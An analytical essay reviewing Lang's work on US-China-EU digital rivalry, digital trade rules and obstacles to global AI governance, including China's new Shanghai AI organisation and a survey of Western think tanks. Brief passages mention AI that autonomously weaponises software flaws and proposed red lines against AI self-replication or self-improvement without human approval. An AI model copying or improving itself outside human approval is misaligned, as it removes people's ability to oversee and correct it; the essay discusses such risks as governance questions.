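
In *Global digital governance*, Lang (2022) names the United States, China and the European Union as the three poles of power in setting digital rules, and puts the United States well ahead. Lang gives figures of $13.1 trillion for the US digital economy, $5.2 trillion for China's and $2.44 trillion for Germany's, the largest in the EU. Lang also cites a comparison by the research institute of the property developer Evergrande, which found China strong in communications and smartphones and weakest in software, internet services and cloud computing. Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, which Raustiala (2024) reviews favourably in *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World*, also discusses these three powers.

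In Lang's view, digital technology changes how states compete but not the logic of power. Lang's examples are mostly American. President Trump's first administration acted against Huawei and started the Clean Network, a programme to keep Chinese carriers, apps and cloud services out of American and allied networks. China replied in September 2020 with a data security initiative. According to the South China Morning Post's *China slams US ‘bullying’ of tech firms, unveils data security initiative*, the initiative opposed stealing data, mass surveillance of other states and back doors in devices. President Biden's administration then invested in domestic innovation, built technology alliances and adopted the idea of a "small yard" with "high fences", meaning strict controls on a limited set of technologies.

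Lang predicted that American restrictions, then centred on supply chains and data, could spread to infrastructure, internet services, trade, finance and contacts between people. The prediction has held up well. Seven weeks later the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban, and limits on American investment in Chinese technology took effect in January 2025. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略*, find that the core of the American policy survived changes of party in the White House. Cai belongs to Lang's circle, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, takes a similar view in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), calling technology the central front in the competition between the two countries.

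Lang writes much less about the measures China itself uses. China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, and Chaisse (2025), in *Intertwined economies, diverging systems*, discusses its export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony alongside American chip controls. Wang Ziyuan (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, describes the two countries as caught in a security dilemma over digital technology. In this account, Chinese moves increased American fears of subversion, Washington tried to push Chinese companies out of its technology system, and China concluded that it needed its own infrastructure. Wang teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, so a scholar inside the Chinese system can say that Beijing contributed to the escalation. Lang's 2022 article presents American containment as the main cause. The difference matters for policy because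 China could slow a mutual escalation by changing its own behaviour, but could only resist containment or wait for it to end.

Lang's hopes for Europe have fared worse. Lang expected disputes over privacy and digital taxes to strain relations between the EU and the United States, and saw room for China and the EU to cooperate because both want states to play a larger role. Such disputes have strained relations, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital services. But the EU approved a new arrangement for sending personal data to the United States in 2023, and in 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European data to China. China and the EU also mean different things by "sovereignty". The European Parliament defines digital sovereignty, in a passage quoted by the 2021 experts, as Europe's ability to act independently,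 and many European governments see dependence on Chinese suppliers as a threat to it.

### Who writes the rules for digital trade

In 2019 Lang assigned rules for the digital economy to intergovernmental bodies such as the WTO, the G20, BRICS and APEC. China had joined WTO negotiations on electronic commerce that January, after staying out of the first round of preparations. The United States did not support the text that negotiators produced in 2024, which covers matters such as electronic signatures and spam but not the free flow of data. Zhou Nianli (2024), in *全球数字贸易治理的主要模式与典型特征*, finds that regional trade agreements are still the basis of digital trade rules and describes four competing models, from the United States, the EU, China and Singapore. The American model dates from a 2000 agreement with Jordan that contained a few non-binding provisions. Singapore, which is small and open,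 does not fit easily into Lang's three poles, and its inclusion suggests that a country can shape rules by writing agreements others want to join.

Lang blamed China's weak position on a late start and inferior technology, which more research spending might fix. *Global Digital Economic and Trade Rules*, a study in Beihang University's journal, finds that China commits itself mostly on older subjects such as paperless trade and offers little on data flows or the protection of source code. It links China's weak voice to this gap, a cause Lang does not consider. If the study is right, China would also have to accept limits on its control over data to strengthen its position, and so give up some of the freedom that the 2021 text claims for every state. Brookings' *China's digital services trade and data governance* points to two other channels of Chinese influence, technical standards bodies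 and the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital projects abroad.

The United States has moved away from the free flow of data that it once promoted. Zhou Hui and Yan Wenguang (2025), in *美国数据跨境监管立场转向*, trace the change to an order that Biden signed in February 2024 to keep Americans' sensitive data from countries such as China. They blame protectionism, the erosion of American technological dominance and an inflated idea of national security. The American limits depend largely on which country receives the data, whereas China's depend more on the kind and amount of data being sent. In March 2024 China relaxed its own rules and exempted many routine transfers from security review, including those needed to book a flight or hotel abroad.

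## What stands in the way of global AI governance

In the 2025 essay on AI, Lang tries to explain why years of summits and declarations have not produced common rules. Rivalry over chips and data, the subject of Lang's 2022 article, is also central to the essay.

In Lang's brief history, AI reached the global agenda in 2017, when the ITU and the XPrize Foundation held the first "AI for Good" summit, and work on it sped up after the breakthroughs in generative AI in 2022. Of the many bodies that have worked on AI since then, Lang gives the UN the leading role. Lang hardly discusses companies in the essay, despite having co-written a study of them a year earlier.

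### Rules that keep changing

The first obstacle Lang identifies is that AI is still young. Lang says it isn't yet widely used, nobody knows where it is heading, and governments keep revising their rules, which makes it hard to settle what a global agreement should cover. Lang's examples of revision all loosen the rules. The EU passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024, but at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the EU had begun to relax its approach. At the same summit, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that too much regulation could destroy a new industry.

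The premise about use was already doubtful in 2025. That August, OpenAI said about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. In a July 2026 newspaper report from Shanghai's World AI Conference, *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立，全球求解AI治理的“人机边界”*, Pan Shaoying (2026) quoted a Chinese vice minister who put AI use among the country's larger industrial firms at more than 30 percent.

But wide use doesn't make agreement easier. Li Yan cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and find it very hard to change once they depend on it. If Lang's premise no longer holds, governments now face the second problem instead of the first.

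Lang was right about the direction in Washington and Brussels. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, writes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI and published a plan for faster development. The report adds that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and that safety lost ground at the summits in Paris and India. The EU has postponed its AI law's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. Other governments moved the opposite way. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans, but in December Trump issued an order meant to weaken state AI laws. China, whose regulation Lang doesn't discuss here, has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

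Lang says the loosening will "certainly" have profound effects on global governance, but doesn't say what they are. The loosening probably makes ambitious rules less likely, though governments that want little regulation at home may find it easier to agree on a low common standard.

### AI as a contest

Lang's evidence that the great powers treat AI as a contest comes mostly from a few weeks in early 2025. In January Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI over four years. Lang doesn't mention that most of the money was to come from private companies. In February Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, which Lang calls Europe's version of Stargate. Around the same time the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Western media called it America's "Sputnik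 moment". Lang concludes that unified global rules become less likely as more powers join the race.

This shows that there is a race, but it doesn't explain why a race should stop countries from agreeing on rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during theirs. Li argues that the obstacle is distrust, because governments that suspect each other won't share data, assess risks together or accept limits on military AI.

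Specific policies also hinder global governance. Gui Changni (2024), an engineer at a state body that tests information security, lists American ones in *人工智能全球治理机制复合体构建探析* (on building a regime complex for AI), including limits on chip exports and data transfers and an attempt to restrict foreigners' use of American cloud services to train large models. Gui argues that such controls hinder AI because the technology develops by spreading.

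Like Lang, both scholars describe the contest mainly as something others started. But in 2017, more than seven years before Stargate was announced, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### National security before shared risks

Lang's third obstacle is the priority governments give to national security. Disinformation and automated cyberattacks threaten everyone, which ought to encourage cooperation, but military uses of AI discourage it. Lang calls the war in Ukraine a laboratory for AI, where the armies use it in drones, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and propaganda. A government that sees this will want the same tools before it agrees to limit them. Lang advises policymakers to seek an advantage without setting off a security dilemma, but doesn't explain how.

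Lang also claims that AI's threat to national security could exceed that of nuclear weapons, because AI is easy to use and spreads quickly. The comparison is about access, and Lang doesn't say that AI could destroy more than a nuclear war. Only a few states can make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, in plants that are hard to hide, while anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it. A RAND report cited in Lang and Zhang's 2026 survey of think tanks partly supports this, warning that AI is lowering the barriers to biological and cyber weapons, while nuclear weapons still require a sophisticated industrial base. But few companies can afford the data centres needed to train the most powerful models, which gives governments something to control until others catch up.

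The claim has a consequence that Lang does not draw. In the same survey, Lang and Zhang summarise a proposal by Michael Vermeer of RAND, who matches AI to older technologies:

- If dangerous AI needs large resources, governments could copy nuclear control, with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- If the risks are limited, they could leave most of the work to the private sector, as with the internet.
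- If almost anyone can build dangerous AI, the closest model is encryption software, where governments had to work with companies.

Lang's premise that AI is easy to use and spreads quickly fits the third case. So if Lang is right about the threat, nuclear arms control is a poor guide to the remedy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model and prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Lang and Zhang report Horowitz and Kahn's article too, but don't take sides.

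The 2025 essay has very little on artificial general intelligence, which Lang describes as machines that can think and act like humans. Lang grants that this future threat could give governments a strong motive to agree, but says that national security comes first for now. In the conclusion, Lang writes that if progress stalls, governance would probably concentrate on helping poorer countries catch up and on managing the risks of existing systems. The essay does not cover what happens if progress continues, as it has. Lang and Zhang themselves cite an April 2026 post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. According to the post, AI that finds software flaws and turns them into weapons on its own is approaching faster.

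### Obstacles that rivalry doesn't explain

Li's explanation is broader than Lang's. Li sees a gap between the governance the world needs and what it has: most rules are voluntary, the ability to detect and trace harm is weak, negotiations take years while the technology changes in months, and rich countries and large companies dominate. Li attributes this gap to geopolitics, the novelty of AI, and the tendency of regulation to lag behind invention. The last two causes would remain even if the United States and China got along.

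Li adds that governments have conflicting goals, such as safety and fast innovation, or national security and the global public interest. One of Li's examples is the US Department of War's action against Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Lang treats national security as a reason for states not to cooperate with each other, but Li's example shows that it can also bring a state into conflict with its own companies.

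Li wants governments to start with the easiest subjects, such as common methods for testing models and tracing deepfakes, and to build trust through small projects. But for extreme risks, Li wants binding red lines. No AI should carry out lethal attacks without human supervision, help anyone make biological weapons, or copy or improve itself without human approval. If a model crossed a line, its developer would have to stop work at once and let a third party investigate.

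This is more specific than anything in Lang's essay, and Li takes the worst risks more seriously. But Li doesn't say who could order a Chinese or American laboratory to stop. Some of the red lines also cover the most disputed areas. In the same volume, Xu Peixi finds governments sharply divided over whether to have a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Gui starts with the risks of AI, which come from flaws in the technology, misuse, effects on national security and competition between states, and argues that each kind needs different institutions. Gui counts more than fifty AI safety initiatives active by 2024, most of them vague and none with authority over the others. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the principles into practice.

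Gui accepts that a single system cannot be achieved and proposes organising the fragments as a regime complex, citing an article on cyberspace that Lang co-wrote in 2023. Companies would handle most technical safety, professional bodies would help with ethics, and states would write the laws. The UN would coordinate, with one centre to assess the science and another where governments report their AI laws and companies report advanced research. The great powers would begin with narrow, informal steps such as sharing information about dangers.

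Gui's regime complex, like others, could survive a good deal of rivalry. Its weak point is the reporting centre, because a company that fears Chinese or American competitors has a strong incentive to report as little as possible.

### China's role

In the last part of the essay Lang presents China as a country that can overcome these obstacles. The basis is Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to Lang's summary, China proposes to:

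- put people first and develop AI for good;
- treat countries as equals, without ideological divisions or exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI;
- test AI systems according to their level of risk;
- write rules by broad consensus while respecting differences between countries' policies;
- support talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI;
- help developing countries close the gap in AI and in their capacity to govern it.

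This is official policy, and Lang reports no objection to any of it. The passage on exclusive groups fits Beijing's complaints about American technology alliances. Respect for policy differences extends cyber sovereignty to AI, and a government could use it to defend censoring chatbots.

Global AI governance has produced the most results in capacity building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on it by consensus. That September China issued an action plan and proposed a "Group of Friends" at the UN. Lang also lists a March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, but doesn't mention that the United States had proposed it. Each country supported the other's resolution. This counts against Lang's argument that rivalry blocks consensus, though neither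 resolution was binding or required either country to give up anything in the AI race.

Lang writes that China attended the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and signed the declarations at each, showing a highly responsible attitude. This is wrong about Seoul. China signed at Bletchley in 2023 and in Paris in 2025. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. China is on neither published list, although it took part in the ministers' meeting. A Chinese company, Zhipu, joined a separate set of voluntary commitments for developers, which may explain the mistake. The error matters because Lang finds it regrettable that the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, when China had not signed in Seoul.

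### New institutions in Geneva and Shanghai

The Brazilian journal *Princípios* accepted the essay on 23 August 2025, three days before the General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so Lang could describe only the drafts. According to Yao, the panel has forty experts, and the first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

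Governments created these bodies despite the obstacles Lang describes, but those obstacles may help explain why the bodies are weak. The panel assesses evidence, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither can bind a state. Two CSIS researchers whom Lang and Zhang cite expected the Dialogue to matter more as a signal of political will than as a source of regulation. Lang and Zhang also cite a Carnegie Endowment analysis of the 2026 summit in India, where the United States fiercely opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance.

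Meanwhile, China built its own organisation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China's State Council website counts 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web, in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries among them, but names neither the United States nor any EU member. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with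 Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The day after the first signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference, attending in person for the first time. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes his programme as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Pan reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and build centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union. Divided evenly among the roughly 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77, the places would come to seven or eight per country a year. The centres may matter more if they come with computing power.

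The Shanghai organisation fits poorly with China's support for UN leadership because it is not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. It also overlaps with a UN-backed network for AI capacity that began work in Geneva the same month. Pan describes the two as complementary, with Shanghai working on rules and Geneva on capacity, but the training places are also capacity building. In Gui's terms, the organisation adds another member to the regime complex and another body for the UN to coordinate. China can reply that a voluntary organisation open to poorer countries is better than waiting for the United States.

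### What Western think tanks write about AI

In their 2026 article, Lang and Zhang examine the contest from the other side. They searched the seven think tanks' websites for work on AI published between January 2023 and April 2026, screened the results by hand and sorted the 911 items into five themes. The seven are RAND, CSIS, the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Bruegel, in Brussels. Yearly output rose from 150 items in 2023 to 391 in 2025, and RAND produced 249 of the 911.

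| Theme | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact and domestic regulation | 269 | 29.5% |
| National strategy and great-power competition | 247 | 27.1% |
| Military applications and security risks | 179 | 19.6% |
| Industry and markets | 122 | 13.4% |
| International cooperation and global governance | 94 | 10.3% |

Competition and military matters together make up almost half of the sample, and global governance about a tenth. This supports Lang's view that rivalry takes up most of the attention, at least in Washington, but the numbers are rough. Lang and Zhang assign each item only one theme, so a paper on both chip controls and international rules counts under just one of them. They don't report whether a second reader would have sorted the items the same way. They chose the think tanks partly from a 2020 ranking, which predates ChatGPT. At least one footnote cites the wrong publication.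 They set out to study the think tanks' influence on policy but mostly measure output, and don't trace whether recommendations led to decisions.

Lang and Zhang's reading of the debates is more useful than their counts. They find that the think tanks have become more practical, less interested in a single breakthrough and more interested in electricity, minerals and skilled workers. The think tanks' aim has shifted partly from containing China to selling American technology to the rest of the world before China does. Lang and Zhang also show that CSIS authors disagree with each other. Some want stricter export controls, while others warn that badly designed ones could speed up China's progress. One takes the risk of human extinction seriously, and another fears that constant talk of doom leads to bad policy.

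The think tanks mostly advise their own governments on how to keep the lead. They recommend better-targeted export controls, faster military adoption of AI, investment in power grids and talent, and common standards with allies. One proposal is to rent advanced chips to China instead of selling them, so that Washington could cut off access at any time. A few authors want cooperation with China as well. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a US House committee in April 2026 that the two countries should consider common safety protocols and channels of communication.

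Lang and Zhang therefore predict that relations between China and the West will follow three tracks. The first is tighter controls on chips, cloud computing, frontier models and military AI. The second is competition in poorer countries to offer cheaper and more usable technology. The third is a limited dialogue on checking models, catastrophic risks and nuclear stability, because both sides need to avoid losing control or misjudging each other. This expectation of dialogue is more hopeful than the 2025 essay and close to Lang's 2014 advice to begin with red lines that all sides share.

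Lang and Zhang advise China to take a rational view of the competition, share its experience of governing AI through Belt and Road digital projects, and make its rules more compatible with those of other countries. The last is the most demanding, because governments asked to recognise Chinese safety tests, for instance, will want to see how China carries them out. Lang and Zhang don't say how much Beijing should disclose.
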